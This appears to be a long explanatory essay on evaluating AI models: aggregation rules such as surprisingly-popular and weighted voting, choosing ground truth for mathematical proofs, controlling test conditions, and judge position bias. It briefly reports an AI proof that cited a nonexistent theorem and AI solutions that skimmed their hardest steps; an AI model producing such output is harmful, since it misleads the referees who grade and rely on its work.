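Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but suppose 80% of people answer "yes" and expect 95% of the group to do the same. The other 20% know the right answer and expect 80% of the group to answer "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". The rule chooses "no" because 20% of people gave that answer, more than predicted.

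This works because the people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others do not. They vote "no" but expect many "yes" votes, so they lower the actual share of "yes" more than the predicted share. In Prelec and colleagues' experiments with people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, according to MIT News.

The rule depends on the assumption that the minority disagrees because it is better informed. If the votes and predictions were the same but the 80% were right and the 20% were mistaken, the rule would still choose the minority's answer.

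Among language models, whether the right answer was more or less popular than predicted varied by test. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried reversing the rule to choose the answer that was less popular than predicted. On 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the reversed rule was right 80% of the time. On the other tests, it did no better than chance.

The result on Humanity's Last Exam reflects those questions more than the rule. Accuracy there was as low as 5.7%, and simply reversing answers that are 5.7% accurate would give 94%. The models were mostly wrong, and few if any of them both knew the answer and expected the others to miss it. An evaluator also could not have known in advance to reverse the rule on this test without ground truth, which the rule was supposed to replace.

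The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was right. Their predictions can therefore help find the consensus answer but add little evidence about whether it is right.

### Where voting helps

Voting improves accuracy in some settings. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models averaged 48.6% on four tests with one reasoned answer per question, and 53.2% with a vote over several. Voting works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gives the right number in 40% of its samples and each of twelve wrong numbers in 5%, the right number wins easily with less than half the votes. But *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that models often concentrate on one wrong answer, in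 which case more samples only reinforce it.

Combining different models helps most when they are about equally accurate. In Chen's tests, three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points on one difficult test. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of mixed ability, the trio's vote was on average 10 points worse than its best member on that test. On Colombian law, the vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

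Choosing models for their diversity modestly reduces errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority voting, versus 15.4 for comparison groups that answered as many questions.

A natural improvement is to give more accurate models more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule called Optimal Weight, which gives a model with accuracy x on a question with K options a weight of ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)]. On a yes/no question, a 95% model gets 2.94 and two 75% models get 1.10 each, or 2.20 together. If the 95% model disagrees with the other two, its answer wins, which fits its 68% chance of being right. With four options, the 95% model gets 4.04 and the other two get 2.20 each, so the pair wins if they agree. If all the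 models are equally accurate, the rule reduces to majority voting.

This is the best possible rule if the accuracies are known and the models err independently. When there is no answer key, Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies from how often the models' answers match.

Their second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses those coincidences. If four models answer yes/no questions, and two are always right while the other two guess, the vote is tied whenever both guessers are wrong. Over many questions, the accurate models always agree with each other, while a guesser agrees with any other model half the time. The original surprisingly popular rule gives the accurate models' agreement less weight because it is predictable, so it breaks the tie in favor of the wrong answer. The inverse rule predicts each vote as if the other models had given the opposite answer. This gives the accurate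 models' agreement more weight, so the rule picks the right answer.

Two copies of one poor model would earn the same bonus, because they also agree on every question. The main proof excludes this by assuming independent errors. In practice, both rules still beat majority voting when the researchers used eight models that included pairs from the same family. With four stronger models, including GPT-4o, the results were:

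| Test | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which response is preferred) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a health program) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small, and on MMLU the best single model still did better. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models shared a wrong answer, majority voting scored 17.2% and Optimal Weight scored 24.8%. Weighting recovered some correct answers that majority voting missed, but about three quarters of its answers were still wrong.

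### Use disagreement to choose what to check

Disagreement between models is more useful for finding doubtful answers than for deciding which answer is right. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right on 63.1%. The split items therefore contained about 251 of the majority's 280 mistakes. An evaluator who checked the split items would find a mistake in 37% of them, compared with 28% of items picked at random.

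The other 29 mistakes were on unanimous items, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of those. For questions that can be reversed, Gorbett and colleagues suggest a test that needs no answer key. The evaluator asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test cannot detect a shared error if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent.

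The evaluator should record each model's answer before it sees the others', because debate may persuade correct dissenters to give in. In the *Minority Sentinel* debates on WinoGrande, where every question has two options, the majority was right in 129 of the 150 splits, or 86%. The overall score implies that unanimous answers were right on about 152 of the other 182 questions, or 84%. If three models were each 86% accurate and made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would be right more than 99% of the time. Debate may have caused some of the unanimous errors, but whatever the cause, checking only the splits would have missed more than half of the majority's mistakes.

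Agreement can also help identify which questions need more samples. In a simulation with Ding's data, stopping once a model's answers had settled took an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. It took fewer samples because it stopped repeating a question once the most common answer was clear, even if that answer was wrong.

When there are too many splits to check, reviewers can use the dissenter calculation to decide which to check first. If a model that is 95% accurate disagrees with two that are 75% accurate on a yes/no question, the majority has a 68% chance of being wrong. If one of three independent models that are each 80% accurate disagrees with the other two, that chance is 20%. Checking splits of the first kind would therefore find more than three times as many majority errors as checking the same number of the second.

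## Choose ground truth that can recognise an unexpected right answer

After picking out the doubtful answers, an evaluator needs something other than the models to determine whether they are right. This can be a stored reference answer, a panel of experts, a computer-checked proof, a program test, or what later happens in the world. One way to compare these checks is by whether a correct answer that nobody expected would pass.

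| Ground truth | Would it accept an unexpected right answer? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stored reference answer | Only if it is equivalent to the stored one | Writing each answer once |
| Expert panel | Yes, if the experts can follow it and the grading rules allow it | Hours of expert time for each answer |
| Computer-checked proof | Yes, if it proves the intended statement | Putting the statement and the proof into code |
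| Program test | Yes, if it checks what the result must do, not one stored output | Writing the test |
| Later outcome | Yes | Waiting, or running an experiment |

### Stored reference answers

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that their authors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second round, which had ten problems. In one of them, a set of non-negative weights adds up to 1, and each weight is selected independently with probability p. The task is to find all values of p for which the selected weights add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

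The value 0.4 fails. With three weights of 1/3, a single weight is less than 0.4, so at least two have to be on. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.4³ = 0.352, which is below 0.4.

The people who posed the problem proved that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works. ProofCouncil, a system from a team at ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and elsewhere, missed the idea behind that result. Instead, it proved that 1/k works for every positive whole number k, and that 2/k works for every whole number k of at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. A grader with "all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶" as the reference answer would have marked these results wrong. The three referees judged the mathematics correct and novel, and asked only for minor revisions.

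Another problem was to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, which means describing a set of objects that they count. Three systems gave different descriptions, none of them the one the authors had found. The referees accepted all three, which would have been impossible if they had only checked for a match with a single stored answer.

Stored answers work better when the answer is one number or expression. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians spent about six weeks compiling 100 research-level questions with known answers, and anyone can grade a new model against them with little effort. After one attempt by each of five models, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty runs each by three of the models reduced that to 16, and three runs by two models that do more reasoning left two. Those two may be very hard, or their stored answers may be wrong, and we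 can't find out which by comparing more model answers with the key.

A match is also weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, because a system can reach the right statement through an invalid proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a language model to compare a system's results with First Proof's published answers, and describes the grades as "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews".

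### Expert panels

For the second round, First Proof ran four AI systems for up to 24 hours each and got 39 solutions, since a technical fault cost one system an answer. Thirty mathematicians refereed them. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and an editorial board turned their reports into one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
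| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the strategy | 19 |

Two instructions made these grades fairer to unusual answers, because neither depended on how closely a solution resembled the authors' proof. Referees could not grade a comprehensible and correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. When they hesitated between minor and major revisions, the editors asked whether they would trust a competent mathematician to make the fix without another review.

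The 17 solutions in the top two grades covered seven of the ten problems. At least five of them differed substantially from the human proofs: ProofCouncil's work on the weights, the three combinatorial descriptions, and a ProofCouncil proof about a randomly disturbed equation. This last proof established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

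Other correct solutions were hard to read. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, describes some as so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. In a topology problem, a system from UCLA used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees worked out what it probably meant, found the argument correct under that reading, and asked for minor revisions. A hurried referee might well have rejected it.

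Panels can also accept bad proofs. The referees noticed that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. One solution quoted a theorem that would have settled the problem at once, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with the hardest step and the citations it depends on.

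*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision, so an error in a proof does not by itself make the result false. In another case, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors in a proof before OSVerify found one that invalidated it. Several clean reports from similar models are weak evidence that a proof is correct, for the same reason that several matching answers are weak evidence that an answer is correct.

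The rule for combining the experts' verdicts matters most for unusual proofs. *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for research mathematics, gave each problem to at least three experts. For the first round of First Proof problems, it counted a solution as correct or incorrect only if every expert agreed, and otherwise as inconclusive. Suppose each of three experts independently recognizes a correct proof 90% of the time. All three will accept it 73% of the time, and a majority will 97% of the time. If the proof is so unusual that each expert recognizes it only 70% of the time, all three will accept it 34% of the time and a majority will 78% of the time.

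Requiring unanimity does protect against bad proofs. If three experts each independently accept a flawed proof 10% of the time, all three will accept it in one case in a thousand, while a majority will accept it in about 28. An evaluator who requires unanimity should re-examine inconclusive answers rather than count them as wrong.

Discarding disputed cases can also change the mix of answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for proof graders from the 39 solutions, excluding one error-prone system and every solution on which the referees disagreed. Only 3 of the remaining 16 proofs were correct, although First Proof's editors had passed 17 of the original 39. The two projects may judge correctness by different standards, but a test like this has few correct proofs that experts disagreed about, and those are the proofs a grader most needs practice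 on.

First Proof changed its scoring for the third round, in October 2026. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could lose points. Declining to answer scored zero, and passing required an average of 0.5. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a 40% chance of being right would average −0.2 by answering, so declining would score better. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five problems and passed three of the other five.

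*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The survey warns against pooling these results with the second round's, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The separate scores were useful because a single grade could have hidden either the model's strength in mathematics or its weakness in scholarship.

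GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to produce. Thirty expert reviewers spent two days grading that round, so checking difficult answers now costs more than producing them.

### Computer-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of the reading needed to check a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, and it doesn't reject a proof for being unusual.

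But Lean checks only the statement it is given. The answer key for the pairs problem from Omni-MATH lists four pairs and omits another solution, (9, 2). A model could write a correct Lean proof that all four pairs are solutions, and the kernel would accept it, but nobody could prove that they are the only solutions. A careless evaluator who saw "checked in Lean" next to the four pairs might think Lean had verified that the list was complete.

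Small details of the translation matter too. The original problem is about positive integers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 0 × 0 − 1 is 0. Lean also counts 0 as dividing 0, so a formal version that omitted the requirement that the numbers be positive would add (0, 0) to the solutions. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to read the formal statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

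OpenAI showed the problem on a large scale in October 2026, when it published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

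A paper that comes with Lean code may still have a main theorem that Lean hasn't checked. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Xena found about 38, or 13%, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. Lean's kernel has checked the corollary, but people still have to check the proof of the full conjecture by reading the paper.

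A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that infinitely many such spaces exist, but a proof about one space cannot establish that.

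The best protection is to fix the formal statement before anyone has an answer. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, had written and checked a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis years before Levent Alpöge proved it in 2026. The community then only had to check that the proof established that statement. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls those contributors the theorem's effective referees and proposes a public registry of open problems stated in this way. An evaluator could do the same on a small scale by having experts approve the formal statements before running any models.

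Most papers have no such statement available, and *The Referee Was Right* still describes formalization as expensive, though it is becoming less so. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. When a model writes the code, the evaluator has to check that the code does not redefine a term or assume the conclusion as an axiom. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through, so evaluators should run important results through a second, independently written checker.

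### Program tests

Program tests take less work and apply to more tasks, but passing one usually proves less. A short program that checks whether m² + n² is divisible by mn − 1 will accept the pair (9, 2), because it tests the property the question asks about. A program that looks the pair up in an answer key will reject it if whoever wrote the key didn't think of it.

Suppose a model has to plan a short delivery route, and the stored solution is 42 km long. The model returns a different route of 40 km. A test that compares the order of the stops marks this answer wrong, but a test that adds up the distances and checks that the route visits every stop marks it right and shows that it is shorter than the stored solution.

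This kind of test shows whether the answer has the listed properties on the inputs tried. It misses problems the list leaves out, such as a bridge too low for the van. It can also miss rare failures. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will all pass about 90% of the time, and even 3,000 will all pass about 5% of the time. Running more tests helps, as does including inputs likely to cause failures, such as empty lists and very large numbers.

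### Later outcomes

Forecasts get their ground truth from events, which do not depend on what anyone expected. But a single event is only weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Suppose several models put the chance of an event at 60%, one puts it at 10%, and the event does not happen. That result was 90% likely under the unusual forecast and 40% likely under the common one, so it favors the unusual forecast by a factor of 2.25. An evaluator who had given the unusual forecast a 20% chance of being the accurate one should now raise that to 36%.

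If the same thing happened on three unrelated questions, the figure would rise to 74%, assuming the dissenter is the accurate forecaster on either all of them or none. The evaluator therefore needs many resolved questions, and newer models may have replaced the tested ones by the time those questions resolve.

Experiments can produce an outcome sooner, but they only show what happened under the conditions tried, and a failed experiment may reflect a poor setup more than a poor idea.

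### When the right answer has changed

A reference answer can match its source and still be wrong if the source has since been corrected. The European Union publishes corrections, called corrigenda, to its laws. The French version of one directive originally required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and a correction changed this to two. If the answer key were based on the original text, a model that answered "two years" would be marked wrong, and a reviewer who checked that text would uphold the mistake.

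Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested how models handle such passages, and registered the questions and methods before running each step. Five models, without access to any documents, each answered 59 questions whose answers differ between the published and corrected texts. Of the 295 answers, 127 committed to one version, and 57 of those (45%) gave the erroneous one. The uncertainty is wide, from 31% to 60%, because every model answered the same questions.

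On three questions, all five models gave the outdated version. One was whether a particular safety test for plastics in contact with food is mandatory. Under the corrected law it is, so a model that answered correctly would have differed from both the other models and an answer key based on the original text.

Gracia then showed the models both versions side by side. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The label made the task easy, so an evaluator can prevent much of this confusion by storing the source, version and date with every reference answer, and by asking which text applied on a stated date.

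The 45% figure should be read with some caution because a single AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and a law student reviewed only a few examples. The erroneous version was also more common for corrections to a law's scope (41 of 77 committed answers), which are the most debatable kind, than for other corrections (16 of 50).

An answer key based on scientific papers can also be wrong because some of those papers have been retracted. Gracia estimates that one collection of papers used to train models contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that the collection doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. Anyone writing a key from the literature should check for retractions first.

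### Tasks with no single right answer

Some tasks have no fact for any of these methods to find. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how human-like a model's replies seem in open-ended conversation. A fixed panel of experts rated each reply and was unanimous on only about half. One rater might find a brief reply cold, while another might see it as respecting the user's privacy.

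GrowLoop handles this by separating cases where the experts agree from cases where they don't. In the first group, the consensus zone, an AI judge has to match the experts' verdict. In the second, the divergence zone, the judge can give any verdict a reasonable person could hold, even if nobody on the panel gave it.

Suppose five experts rate 100 replies as good or bad. They all agree on 50 and split three to two on the other 50. A judge matches them on 45 of the first group and matches the majority on 25 of the second, so it scores 70% against the majority labels. But on each of the 25 split replies it supposedly got wrong, two of the five experts agreed with it. It is more informative to report 90% agreement on the replies where the experts were unanimous, and separately how many of the other 50 verdicts were reasonable.

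Expert consensus is a suitable ground truth for human-likeness, because the experts' perception is what is being measured. It works less well for factual questions, because experts can agree on something false. If an unusual answer to a factual question comes with an argument or evidence, the experts should see it before their verdict becomes final.

Even when a question has a correct answer, a single score mixes up validity, quality and novelty. In First Proof's second round, three systems correctly solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. Two of them even reused its labels without crediting it. Those solutions were valid but not very novel. ProofCouncil's answer about the weights was valid and novel, though incomplete.

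Novelty needs its own check, usually a literature search. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had usefully found existing papers that the maintainer of a database of those problems did not know about, but it had not produced new mathematics.

Valid answers also vary in quality. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) scored Lean code on five qualities beyond correctness, including clarity and use of the existing library. Six judge models compared the first version of a contribution, which Mathlib's reviewers had sent back, with the version the reviewers later accepted. The models preferred the accepted version between 63.5% and 80.8% of the time. This may be accurate enough to help a reviewer, but a checked proof shouldn't be marked wrong because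 of a low quality score.

Ratings of novelty and promise can change once someone tries an idea. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned research ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Reviewers of the original proposals had favored the model's ideas. After the projects were completed, scores for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

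## Set up a controlled comparison

An evaluator with a ground truth can count how many right answers each of two models gives, but the difference in their scores may still come from the test conditions. A case from early 2025, in which two tests used a model with the same name, shows how much those conditions can matter.

### One model, two scores

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group, developed with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) reported at release that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool. Epoch AI tested o3-mini in its own set-up and got 11%.

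Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's results differ from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that prompts a model, runs its tools and collects its answer), let the model do more computing, or used an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used.

If the 180 problems all stayed in the later collection of 300, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap between the two scores. OpenAI's 32% on 180 problems is about 58 right answers, and Epoch AI's 11% on 290 is about 32. Epoch AI left out 10 of the 300 problems as public examples. Even if o3-mini solved all 10 in OpenAI's run, at least 48 of its right answers were on problems that Epoch AI also used, while Epoch AI's run solved only about 32 problems in total.

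Access to Python doesn't explain it either, since Epoch AI's set-up also lets models run Python. The computing budget is a more likely cause. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old one. That implies a limit of about 100,000 when it tested o3-mini. The scaffold could also matter a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% with a public scaffold and 61% with its internal one.

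The two results support the conclusion that o3-mini could solve about a third of the problems under some conditions and about a ninth under others. They do not show how much of the gap came from the scaffold and how much from the budget. They also provide little evidence about other models. A model that scored 20% in Epoch AI's set-up would look worse than o3-mini when compared with OpenAI's figure and much better when compared with Epoch AI's, but only the comparison with Epoch AI's figure would be fair.

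To attribute a difference to the models, an evaluator can work in this order:

1. Write down the conditions and what will count as a correct answer.
2. Run both models on the same prompts under those conditions.
3. Run one model again, to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.
4. Grade the answers without the models' names, and in both orders if a judge compares them in pairs.
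5. If a difference remains, change one condition at a time and see whether it persists.

### Conditions to keep equal

| Condition | How an inequality can look like ability |
|---|---|
| Prompt text | Only one model gets a clear instruction or a worked example |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's prompt) | Only one model has instructions to check its work |
| Tools | One model runs code while the other calculates unaided |
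| Reasoning budget | One model runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer |
| Number of attempts | One score counts the best of several tries |
| Sampling settings | One model runs at a temperature that suits it and the other does not |
| Model version | The tested version is not the one people can use |
| Answer format | The grader recognizes one model's usual wording and not the other's |

Two scores on the same test may come from different prompts and settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs that run GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Each program has its own prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. One program sends a short system prompt to some models, a long one to certain Claude models and none to reasoning models.

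On a simple test, such differences may not matter much. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same program varied about as much. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its independent results, so the o3-mini gap is not typical.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of harmless rewording in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*. They gave three models 150 tasks that involve calling software functions, each in four versions that differed only in details such as spacing or a general reminder to use the tools. A model's average score changed by at most 2 percentage points between versions, which would be enough to reverse a close comparison. The published figures imply that any two versions gave different results on 0.3% to 4.4% of matched runs.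 The paper's estimate that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning is too high, because it compares the spread of single results with the spread of whole-test scores.

The number of attempts can have a much larger effect. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on any one try will have a best-of-four score of about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). It would seem to beat a model that solves 40% on a single try, although it is only half as reliable.

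A grader that requires a particular answer format can penalize a model for its phrasing. In April 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a reply to multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this change raised the overall index of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 and that of the larger Llama 4 Maverick from 49 to 50. The gap between them shrank from 13 points to 7, so almost half of the original gap came from the grader.

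The conditions an evaluator requests may also differ from the ones the model gets. Epoch AI found that one cloud service never received the reasoning setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Other services cut answers short. In an early FrontierMath run, Epoch AI had to mark 21 of 290 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro as incorrect because the service kept returning errors. The model scored 10%, so the errors affected almost as many problems as it solved. Evaluators should check the logs for token counts, errors and unfinished answers before comparing scores.

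The test's version should also be recorded. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after the update come from different tests.

Testing two models with identical settings can be unfair. MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, a customer-service test, differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. An evaluator who wants to know which model does better in a particular product should use that product's settings for both. If the aim is to find the most each model can do, it makes more sense to give each its best set-up, with the same effort spent on finding it and the same limits on cost and attempts. Problems arise when one model gets its best set-up and the other gets the standard one.

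Some settings can't be equalized. For example, the one-word census found that many services ignore the temperature setting. The evaluator can then use each service's default, as Epoch AI usually does, and describe the result as a comparison of services as well as models.

### Change one factor at a time

When two set-ups differ in several ways, the evaluator can start with one and change a single condition, keeping the model and prompts fixed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* did this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models complete tasks on a computer. Anthropic kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits to no limits. The score rose by 6 percentage points.

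Tests at intermediate resource levels helped explain the increase. Raising resources to three times the recommended amount cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score changed no more than chance could explain, because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Removing the limit cut crashes by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic suggests being skeptical of leads under 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups match.

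If you change a factor for only one model, you can miss that it affects another model differently. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing standard data science packages, which uses up the memory when the limit is tight. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which models do better.

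To detect this, an evaluator can test both models under both conditions, as in this invented example:

| | Tight memory limit | Generous memory limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52% | 64% | 12 points |
| Model B | 56% | 60% | 4 points |

Model B is ahead by 4 points under the tight limit and behind by 4 under the generous one. Averaging the columns would give both models 58% and hide that each is better in one setting.

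The o3-mini case needed the same kind of comparison. Someone with access to both scaffolds could have run the same model version on the same 290 problems, first with Epoch AI's scaffold and token limit, then with only the limit raised, and then with only the scaffold changed to OpenAI's. A fourth run with both changes would have shown whether OpenAI's scaffold helped mainly because it could use more tokens.

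### Swap the order and hide the names

Pairwise grading also requires controlling for the order of the answers, because judge models often favor an answer for its position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, each presented in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs, a small Qwen model on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%.

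If a verdict changes with the order of the answers, the evaluator can't use it to tell which answer is better. The judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong answer in the other, so it is right exactly half the time. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict was stable. That is better than chance, but a stable verdict can still be wrong.

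Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, separate the judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. Their judges rate each pair from +2 (the answer in the first position is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the average preference for one model's answers and b is the average preference for the first position, then:

average rating with that model first = q + b

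average rating with that model second = −q + b

Suppose the ratings average +1.2 when model A's answers come first and −0.2 when they come second. Half the difference gives q = 0.7, and half the sum gives b = 0.5. Model A is better according to this judge, but by 0.7 rather than 1.2.

Among real judges, b was +0.89 for a Nemotron model, which preferred the first position, and −0.33 for both a DeepSeek and a Qwen model, which preferred the second. The researchers also ran a tournament in which the answer listed first always occupied the first position. Nemotron picked the first of four listed answers 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, although the order was almost unrelated to quality.

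The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice and count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. Gondara and colleagues give 1 point for two wins, 0 for two losses and half a point for anything else. A judge that often fails to pick the same answer in both orders will give many half points, which pull every model's win rate toward 50%, so win rates from different judges aren't directly comparable. Randomizing the order requires half as many judgments and balances the bias over many prompts, but the evaluator can't tell which verdicts depended on position.

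Position bias matters most in close comparisons. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared a stronger model with a weaker one from the same family ten times in each order. Individual verdicts varied, but the same model won overall every time.

The grader also shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. The mathematicians who refereed First Proof's second round didn't know either. Removing the model's name from the file isn't enough if the answer opens with that name, and a judge model may still favor a familiar style.

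Evaluators can also be biased, so they should set the criteria for success before reading any answers. The contest problem about pairs asked for solutions "in explicit form", and it would be reasonable either to accept GPT-5's equation as explicit enough or to require the answer to show how to generate the pairs. An evaluator who chooses between these standards after learning which model wrote the answer can easily favor a preferred model. The criteria should also cover unfinished answers, refusals and which run will count.

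### Length, style and the Maverick episode

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) mentioned that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 in Chatbot Arena's visitor votes, which placed it second. The Decoder reported on 12 April that the released version ranked 32nd when LMArena, which runs the site, tested it.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes were genuine, but voters were judging a different model from the one people could download.

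LMArena also publishes a ranking adjusted for style, in which the experimental version came fifth. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which dates from 2024. The ordinary ranking estimates a strength for each model from its wins and losses. The adjusted version estimates the effect of style at the same time. With length as the only style feature, it can be written as:

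log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + g × z

Here g is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes, and z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give a z of 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02. The full method adds similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect.

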